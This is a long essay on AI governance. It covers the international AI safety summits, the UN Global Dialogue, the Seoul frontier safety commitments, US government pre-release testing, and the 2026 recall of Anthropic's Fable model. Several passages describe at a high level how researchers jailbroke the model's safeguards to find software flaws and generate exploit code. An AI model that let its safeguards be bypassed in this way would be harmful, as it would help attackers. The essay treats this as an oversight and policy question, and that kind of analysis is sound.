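The British government published five objectives for the first summit, at Bletchley Park, two months before it opened on 1 November 2023. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI, and the fifth concerned the good that AI could do. A union more concerned about jobs could still raise the subject, but it was not among the summit's objectives.

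The UK government then published reading material for the summit. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, published on 25 October, and a guide to safety practices, published two days later. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, released their own safety policies on the same day as the guide, so they could arrive having already done something the host wanted.

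The countries could agree on the Bletchley Declaration on the first day only because diplomats had negotiated the wording beforehand. Objections first raised at a roundtable that morning probably came too late to change it. The chair's summary was easier to influence, because the British government wrote it and the other countries did not have to sign it.

On the second day, several governments and the leading companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. Participants also raised stricter ideas, such as turning voluntary commitments into law and making companies prove that a model is safe before deploying it. The chair listed these for later summits. Such a list is not binding, but campaigners can ask the next host what has been done about it.

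A summit also gives companies a deadline. Few chief executives want to appear beside a prime minister with nothing to announce, so a company may publish a policy that its staff have been discussing for months. The promises that are easiest to arrange in time usually require the least of the company.

### Four summits and four ways of counting

| Summit | Attendance | Civil society's place | Main results |
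|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 150 representatives | A small invited group | Declaration, testing plan, scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person | Limited, with a promise of more | Company safety commitments, network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 participants | Wider programme and busy fringe events | Declaration without the US and UK, a public-interest AI foundation |
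| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants | Open to the public, but reportedly absent from the main discussions on the chief executives' day | Non-binding declaration |

The attendance figures measure different things. The British figure of 150 covers ministers, executives, academics and civil-society leaders over both days. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put Bletchley at 100 without saying whom they counted. Their figure for New Delhi is 4,000 times the British one for Bletchley, and probably includes many people who came for the accompanying exhibition.

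### What companies promised at Seoul

More than 100 unions and civil-society organisations signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity" because it had excluded workers and others directly affected by AI. Six months later, ten governments and the EU promised in the Seoul Declaration to "actively" include a wide range of groups, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also agreed to link their publicly funded safety institutes. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

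The best-known promises made at Seoul were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The signatories include Chinese, Korean, French, Canadian and Emirati developers as well as American ones, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

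Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, but not all did so in time. In the framework, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and explains how it will test for the risk, which safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

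Suppose a company decides that none of its models should help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. It tests a new model, finds that the model gives such help, adds filters and tests again. If testers still get the dangerous answers and nothing else works, the company must not release the model, even if a rival is about to release something similar.

However, each company sets its own threshold and can do all the testing itself. The text mentions input from governments only "as appropriate", and lets companies withhold some sensitive commercial information. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that it involves nobody.

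The Seoul text was more demanding than what companies had brought to Bletchley. Seven companies had described their safety policies at Bletchley, while the sixteen that signed at Seoul agreed that under some conditions they would have to stop developing or deploying a model. Meta signed at Seoul but refused to sign the EU code a year later, citing legal uncertainty. It may have refused because the code is linked to a law.

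Civil-society groups and technology experts wanted mandatory commitments instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute could test a model only if its developer agreed. Just before the Seoul summit, the AI Safety Institute reported that all five models it had tested remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it did not name the models, so customers could not tell from the results which companies to avoid.

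### A wider agenda in Paris

France organised the third summit around five subjects: AI in public services, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, the sole purpose of the Bletchley summit, was now part of a much longer agenda. Some civil-society participants welcomed the change. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told *Computer Weekly* she hoped Paris would be "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society's participation.

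The summit's most concrete result was Current AI, a foundation that aims to widen access to good datasets and fund open-source tools. Its backers include the governments of France, Germany, India and Kenya, several philanthropies, and companies including Google and Salesforce. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital praised it because, in his experience, the events that matter produce institutions and money rather than encouraging statements. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute expected the funders to press for different priorities, and thought much would depend on who sat on its board.

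Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that the US and UK governments refused to sign the summit's joint declaration. A British spokesperson said only that the government signed initiatives that were in the national interest. US Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to attack "excessive regulation", and European leaders promised to cut red tape.

The main reason for the split was probably that the United States had a new president, who took a very different view of AI safety from his predecessor. The hosts could do little about that by negotiating the wording. The longer agenda also gave each government more to object to.

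### Did New Delhi's size make it inclusive?

India had a good case for calling its summit the most open so far. It was the first in the series held in what Alanoca and Okolo call a global majority nation, and the first that people could attend without an invitation. The organisers spoke of "democratization" and argued that middle powers could reshape an AI industry that a few rich countries dominate. The social scientist Alondra Nelson applauded the decision to let in a wider public, though she criticised other parts of the event.

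Nelson complained that civil-society organisations were missing from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of major technology companies attended. She made the point on the summit's only all-women panel, in the last session of the last day, in what Alanoca and Okolo describe as a far-off room. The summit's dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people from attending.

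Security may explain part of this, since hosts usually restrict access when heads of government and famous executives are present. But a host could still admit a dozen campaigners and let one of them speak. The evidence also comes mainly from critics who attended. A full list of the speakers in each session would show how typical their experience was.

Attendance figures are a poor measure of influence, because a student who visits an exhibition counts the same as a campaigner who questions a chief executive, though only the campaigner has a chance to get an answer. At the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Alanoca and Okolo argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is not actively engaged.

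The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027. The city already hosts AI for Good, an annual summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, according to Alanoca and Okolo. They want civil society to help design the agenda for the 2027 summit, which would involve it several months before the summit starts.

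### A UN forum for every country

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. All 193 member states may take part, along with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. They discuss international cooperation and share what has worked in their own countries, but do not negotiate rules.

The United States opposed even this modest mandate. At the launch in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the United States was the only country to push back. China backed the process and warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

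The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The General Assembly had specified seven subjects, which the organisers grouped into four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access, together with open-source AI
- safe and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national rules
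- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) nevertheless describe an American "absence", presumably because nobody more senior came.

The attendance figures for the dialogue are as inconsistent as those for the summits. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. On the opening day, the Estonian co-chair put the number at more than 4,000, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two days later, the co-chairs put it at 2,200. Some of these figures may count registrations and others the people who came.

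Participants also heard from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the same resolution created. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the panel's preliminary report, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This left the Dialogue to draw conclusions, although it has no power to act on them.

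### Capacity or safety first?

Before the session, the organisers received 1,532 written submissions. Civil society sent more than any other group, and more than half came from Asia and Africa. In one question, respondents could choose up to four priorities from the General Assembly's seven subjects. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

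Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the co-chairs that more than 100 countries had recently taken no part in international work on AI. Governments in those countries may reasonably want engineers and reliable electricity before they take a position on safety thresholds. They also need trained officials to check whether a foreign company's model is safe, so some capacity-building also contributes to safety.

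The ranking may exaggerate the disagreement, because respondents could choose both capacity-building and safety. The technology trade association CCIA (2026), for example, selected both. If 80 out of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 75 chose safety, capacity-building would rank first despite the wide support for safety.

Respondents also meant different things by "safety". CCIA did not choose human rights or transparency as priorities, but proposed grouping both with safety. The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026), which organised a series of side meetings, asked the UN to look beyond nuclear and biological risks, give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and consider the people who label data for AI companies. A developer of frontier models could also put safety first but mean mainly nuclear and biological risks.

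Aneja and Gupta object to the emphasis on capacity for another reason. They argue that it treats a lack of AI as a deficit to fix and distracts from who profits when a risky technology spreads. Their warning is fair for a programme that consists mainly of buying American or Chinese services, but it applies less to training regulators, judges or independent testers.

### Who got the floor

Before the session, the organisers published a draft programme, the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows how they later changed it. The hours below exclude the ceremonies and the scientific panel's presentation, and count the time for two simultaneous discussions only once.

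| Part of the programme | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by governments | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Opening plenary for all groups | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Discussions of the four themes | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Panel on other AI initiatives | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Closing plenary for all groups | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |

Governments gained an hour to themselves, and the closing plenary, where all groups were supposed to draw conclusions together, was cut by half. Longer thematic discussions made up for most of the lost time. Companies, academics and civil society never had a session of their own, and under the draft they could only "follow" the government speeches. For the 2025 launch, the UN had planned to intersperse these groups' statements among those of governments, so ministers who stayed in the room would have heard them.

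These planned hours don't show how long each group spoke. A government and another participant co-chaired each thematic discussion. Gabon's digital minister, for instance, chaired the first with the co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai. Others who wanted to speak had to sign up beforehand. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* begins with UN officials, the two chairs and a long conversation between the president of Estonia and the head of the ITU. The people on the list would speak only after scheduled items like these and a panel.

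Five civil-society coalitions complained afterwards that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they also asked the organisers to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list, to stop changing panels in the last two weeks before a session, and to give attendees who did not get to speak another way to contribute. They praised the co-chairs' careful work, so they seem to have regarded these as faults that could be fixed by the next session.

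### What the session produced

The co-chairs published a summary in which they identified four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills call for sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
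- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Two of these four include capacity-building. None is about the safety of frontier models, even though most groups other than governments had put safety first. This may be because governments had more speaking time, or because the co-chairs were looking for agreement. Everyone can support more training, whereas a limit on what companies may build would have divided the participants.

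Before the summary came out, the civil-society coalitions urged the co-chairs to adopt a precautionary approach and to call for bans or moratoriums on some uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance. They also wanted limits on systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The four areas of agreement contain no such ban.

Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and a network for cooperation on capacity-building, and pressed for a global fund for AI. The organisers set up an online hub with more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and other groups. El Salvador's co-chair said participants had submitted initiatives that were "already happening", so the total is a poor measure of what the session achieved.

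The session did not produce a negotiated declaration, and no company accepted a new enforceable limit on its models there. The UN says it deliberately avoided negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing. This also meant that the United States could not block the text or weaken it line by line. However, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight. A government that dislikes a passage can say that it never agreed to it.

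The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The UN calls the Dialogue annual, but participants in a Brookings discussion that July noted that the General Assembly had so far mandated only one more session.

### Visas and hotel bills

An open invitation does little for people who cannot get a visa or pay for a week in Geneva. The UN offered travel support to selected participants from developing countries. The General Assembly requires the UN to publish contributions of money or other help, and the UN named four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. None of them is an AI company, which avoids one obvious conflict of interest.

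Participants can face visa problems that money does not solve. The five coalitions asked the organisers to help people, particularly those from the Global South, get visas before the next session in New York. Most foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States, whose government has little enthusiasm for the Dialogue. The rules for the Geneva session also required participants to have the backing of an organisation.

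Written submissions and online consultations are much cheaper than conferences, and they seem to have included more people from Asia and Africa than a conference could. But someone who only sends a submission cannot reply when a minister or an executive says something misleading.

### Side events and the official record

People who cannot get onto the main stage often organise a meeting nearby. At the Paris summit, some participants thought the fringe events were among the best parts. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said people at these events felt freer to express anger about the power of a few companies.

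AI Safety Connect holds such meetings at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, about every six months. In New Delhi it ran a day of panels and demonstrations, along with a closed workshop. At another session, on 20 February 2026, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia spoke alongside the head of the OECD and a World Bank vice-president, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

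The OECD's Mathias Cormann wanted companies and governments to coordinate how they report AI incidents, which could eventually lead to an international response centre. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo warned that safety standards have no effect in a country without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for slowing the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also said that investors like him no longer had much influence over the leading companies.

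The meeting had its own conflicts of interest. Its sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and the investment firm of the moderator, Eileen Donahoe. The ministers could report what they heard to their governments, but there is no sign that the meeting changed the summit's declaration, which diplomats would have largely settled by then.

The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, held a meeting in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, where participants criticised the world's reliance on voluntary safety commitments. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) records a complaint that no independent international institution could check whether anyone kept these commitments. The organisers and others in their network then made written submissions to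 the UN Dialogue. In Geneva, a representative of the Global Network Initiative spoke on one of the official panels.

The day after the Dialogue ended, the same two organisations helped run another meeting in Geneva, "Governing AI Together". The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) lists 180 participants: 70 from civil society, 39 from foundations or standards bodies, 35 from universities and think tanks, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Civil society was, unusually, the largest group, but few of those present could change a law or a product.

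Both UN co-chairs answered a moderator's questions, and a Swiss official described preparations for the 2027 summit in Switzerland. Participants then split into four groups, which concluded that international meetings on AI had given people places to talk but had not shown how their contributions affected the results. One session included a proposal for community assemblies around the world, with a formal way to submit their conclusions to the next Dialogue. Another included plans for a report on AI safety in the Global South, where models can be easier to jailbreak because developers have done less to protect them in local languages. The researchers hope to finish the report in time for the summit.

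The criticism came from discussions held under the Chatham House Rule, and it is unclear whether the co-chairs heard it before they published their summary. The four areas of agreement in the summary include support for working with all groups, which the participants wanted, but no promise to explain what happens to submissions. The report of the meeting came out on 21 August. The UN appointed the co-chairs of the New York session in October, and they are free to use or ignore the report.

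Elsewhere in Geneva on 8 July, a new commission on AI held its first meeting. The commission, which the ITU helped launch, had about 44 members, including several heads of state and government, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues mention no civil-society members.

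## Private channels between AI companies and governments

In 2026 the US government tested a frontier model and kept one off the market through private channels that did not include civil society. Delegates at the UN dialogue in Geneva could debate the dangers of frontier models, but they could not do either of these things.

### From public promises to testing agreements

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to let outsiders do some of the testing, and to guard the models against theft. The promise to test applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market, so existing products were exempt. Eight more companies signed that September.

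Vice-President Kamala Harris met union, consumer and civil rights leaders that July, but they were not parties to the deal. The White House published the final text, so outsiders could later compare it with what the companies did. They found that some companies had kept their promises much better than others.

A government needs access to a model to test it, even when testing has already been promised. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

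According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can learn little about how well a model could hack if it refuses every question about hacking, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

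No forum of companies, governments and civil society has comparable access. But CAISI cannot make companies fix the problems it finds, and NIST calls the resulting improvements voluntary. Companies can also decline to take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to sign an agreement.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which also needs companies' consent, helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The other testers included the US government and private firms, and together they spent thousands of hours on the work.

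Governments can publish the results of private testing. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports. The US has since become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order.

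### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed their approach. No public consultation seems to have preceded the order.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still in development.

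If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The government could have the model for more than 30 days before the public gets it, although news reports have often described the 30 days as a period before public release. For example, if a company planned to give the model to trusted partners on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, officials could start work on 2 August, 60 days before public release.

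The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. NIST, which contains CAISI, is only consulted. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order doesn't tell officials how to test a model during the 30 days, and it is unclear whether CAISI's evaluations will be part of the process or run alongside it. The classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify.

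Developers have little protection if they disagree with the NSA. The order sets no deadline for an answer, and WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the classified record makes a designation hard to challenge.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. A White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’*, 2026).

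The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose pre-release access to American models, even if their developers wanted its help.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

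At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was a recall, because Fable had already been on sale for three days, though people sometimes call it a hold on the model's release.

Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later tested several older, weaker models, and all could produce the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity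 executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Amazon had a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and also develops its own. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk rather than on a phone call. The government has not published that evaluation.

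Kessler also said other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine applications for export licences. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, and the other departments do not have to approve these letters.

### Was the order legal?

As legal grounds, the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

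Lawyers doubted that these grounds were enough. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from all countries, including close US allies. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

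Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's probable reply. Fable's users see only its answers, not its code or numerical weights. But a rival could train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, so Commerce might argue that access gives away the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct its source code with a lot of work.

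No court settled the question, so the government could use the same power again. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had been using Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

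Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company offered the government, including earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. Customers had to accept the extra refusals but had no part in the negotiations.

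Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter lifting the controls contains no criteria for reimposing them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented Legion LegalTech, so it had reason to stress the protections customers lacked, but Anthropic also wanted a clear and transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models.

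Testing before release had not prevented any of this. The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI later judged both the original and the improved versions "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department, which recalled the model, had experts who thought its safeguards were good. They may have reached that view only after the order, or Commerce may have had classified reasons for the recall that they did not share.

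There is still a case for acting first. Officials had learned of a possible way to misuse a powerful hacking tool and could not know how many other people had found it. If the danger had been real, waiting for a consultation could have done permanent harm, whereas they could reverse a shutdown. That argument justifies a shutdown of a few days better than one of 18 days, particularly since Anthropic could show that weaker models did the same thing.

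### How voluntary is the voluntary framework?

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners that day. It made the model generally available on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. The executive order rules out any compulsory licence for new models, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

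The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement involuntary pre-approval in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning group with very different politics, makes a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The government also has influence as a customer. In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company negotiating over a release may therefore also be thinking about its federal contracts. In a public forum, other participants could at least ask about the connection.

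### Lunch at Évian and a meeting at Stanford

Some closed discussions are not secret. The hosts announce the meeting and name some of the guests, but ordinary civil-society groups cannot get in.

France held the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. It invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Salesforce and several start-ups to a working lunch with national leaders on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Most of the leaders represented countries whose citizens had just lost access to Fable, which went offline on 12 June because of an American order. There is no public record of whether anyone raised this at the lunch. The known invitees include no civil-society guests, though France may have invited others.

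The AI for Good Global Commission, which met in Geneva the day after the UN dialogue, is also mostly a body for leaders. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it with Salesforce's chief executive and the head of the ITU, and its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. Tanner and colleagues identify no members from civil society, but more than half the seats are unaccounted for, so civil society may hold some of them.

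On 21 July the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, held a meeting with the US State Department. By Hoover's count, 47 foreign technology policymakers, diplomats, State Department officials and policy leaders from AI companies attended. Two Hoover scholars were among the speakers. Hoover mentions no civil-society participants and doesn't name the company speakers.

The foreign officials heard fairly consistent arguments against broad regulation. One participant warned that compulsory risk assessments and audits hurt small companies more than large ones, and several speakers wanted narrow rules for specific risks. Someone from a consumer group might have asked who would check the large companies if audits weren't compulsory.

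Participants also discussed protecting children and praised Lantern, a programme through which companies share signs of child sexual exploitation. They said its members had exchanged more than two million such signals in three years. Some recommended including child-development experts and young people in these policy discussions, though the attendee list included neither group. Sarah Shirazyan, the Hoover fellow who opened the meeting, said that "no government, company, or university can meet this moment alone," a list that omits civil society.

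A meeting like this gives companies time with the officials who may regulate them, but it doesn't give those officials the access to models that makes CAISI's private work valuable. Little in the published account would have been dangerous for a campaigner to hear.

### Private channels and forums compared

| | Private channels | Multi-stakeholder forums |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Selected companies and officials | Companies, governments and civil society, often with academics |
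| Depth of access | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Mostly documents, testimony and public models |
| Speed | Hours, in the case of the Fable order | More than nine months for the EU code |
| Public record | Announcements and some test results, but no text of the US framework | Often drafts or summaries, though some dialogues publish nothing |
| Output | Test findings, fixes and limits on release | Guidance, codes, declarations and promises |
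| Recourse for those affected | Lawsuits or questions from lawmakers, usually afterwards | Comments on drafts, complaints or a public resignation |

Outsiders have little recourse in either column. Civil-society groups could comment on the EU code, but the final version dropped protections they wanted. They at least knew about the code while it was being drafted, whereas Fable's customers learned of the order only after their service had stopped.

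### What secrecy protects

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train its model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worried American intelligence agencies. Unfixed jailbreaks and trade secrets also need to stay confidential, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum's channel. Companies that feared leaks might stop giving CAISI access to their models with the safeguards removed.

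These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the whole framework. It presumably contains ordinary rules on how a company requests a designation, who qualifies as a trusted partner and how officials must protect what they receive. A hacker would learn nothing useful from a deadline or an appeals procedure. Publishing these rules would let a hospital or small internet provider check whether it could apply for early access, and let a developer outside the August briefing prepare for a review.

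Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court for months when Commerce recalled its models, and many people wondered whether the recall was connected to the court case. The center accepts that the recall may have been legitimate. Published criteria would have let the government show that it would treat any other company the same way.

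Lawmakers objected to the method as well as the decision. House members told the Commerce Department six days after the order that it raised questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

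Outsiders with the right expertise could have told officials within days whether the danger was new. Adding a few campaigners to the meetings might not have changed the result, because they would have needed technical advice to judge Amazon's report, and Commerce could have ignored them.

### Letting some outsiders in

The simplest reform would be for CAISI to publish its results again. It could wait until the company had fixed the problems, then describe what it tested and how serious they were, leaving out working attacks. The joint American and British reports of 2024 are a precedent. CAISI would still be open to pressure, because it depends on voluntary access and so has a reason not to embarrass the companies that grant it.

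Some evidence will have to stay classified, but outsiders with security clearances could examine it. The executive order already permits officials to share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate". The United States already uses cleared outsiders in an even more sensitive setting. Since 2015, the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint independent lawyers to argue against the government in secret when a case raises a new legal question.

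A similar panel for AI might include security researchers, specialists in biological risk and someone chosen by civil-society groups. Commerce could still stop a dangerous model at once, but its order would expire after, say, seven days unless the panel had reviewed the evidence. In the Fable case, the panel could have run Amazon's prompts on older models to see whether they found the same flaws. Anthropic reported running this test within the 18 days.

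The panel would need a standard for deciding how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Under the first test, the Amazon technique would probably have scored low. But the companies have an interest in a standard that rarely takes their products off the market, so governments and independent researchers should help set the thresholds.

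Experts with security clearances would not replace a public process, because the government would decide who received a clearance and could leave out its critics. An expert who lost the argument could not tell the public why, and a civil-society group would have to take its own representative's word that the review had been fair.

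## How promises are checked and how often they are kept

Civil-society groups can compare what a company promised in public with what it did, even though they cannot see into private channels. To do this well, they need a promise precise enough that a breach would be clear, evidence of the company's conduct, an assessor the company does not control, published findings and a consequence for breaking the promise.

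### One vague promise and one precise one

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to work on "protecting children", among other things. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

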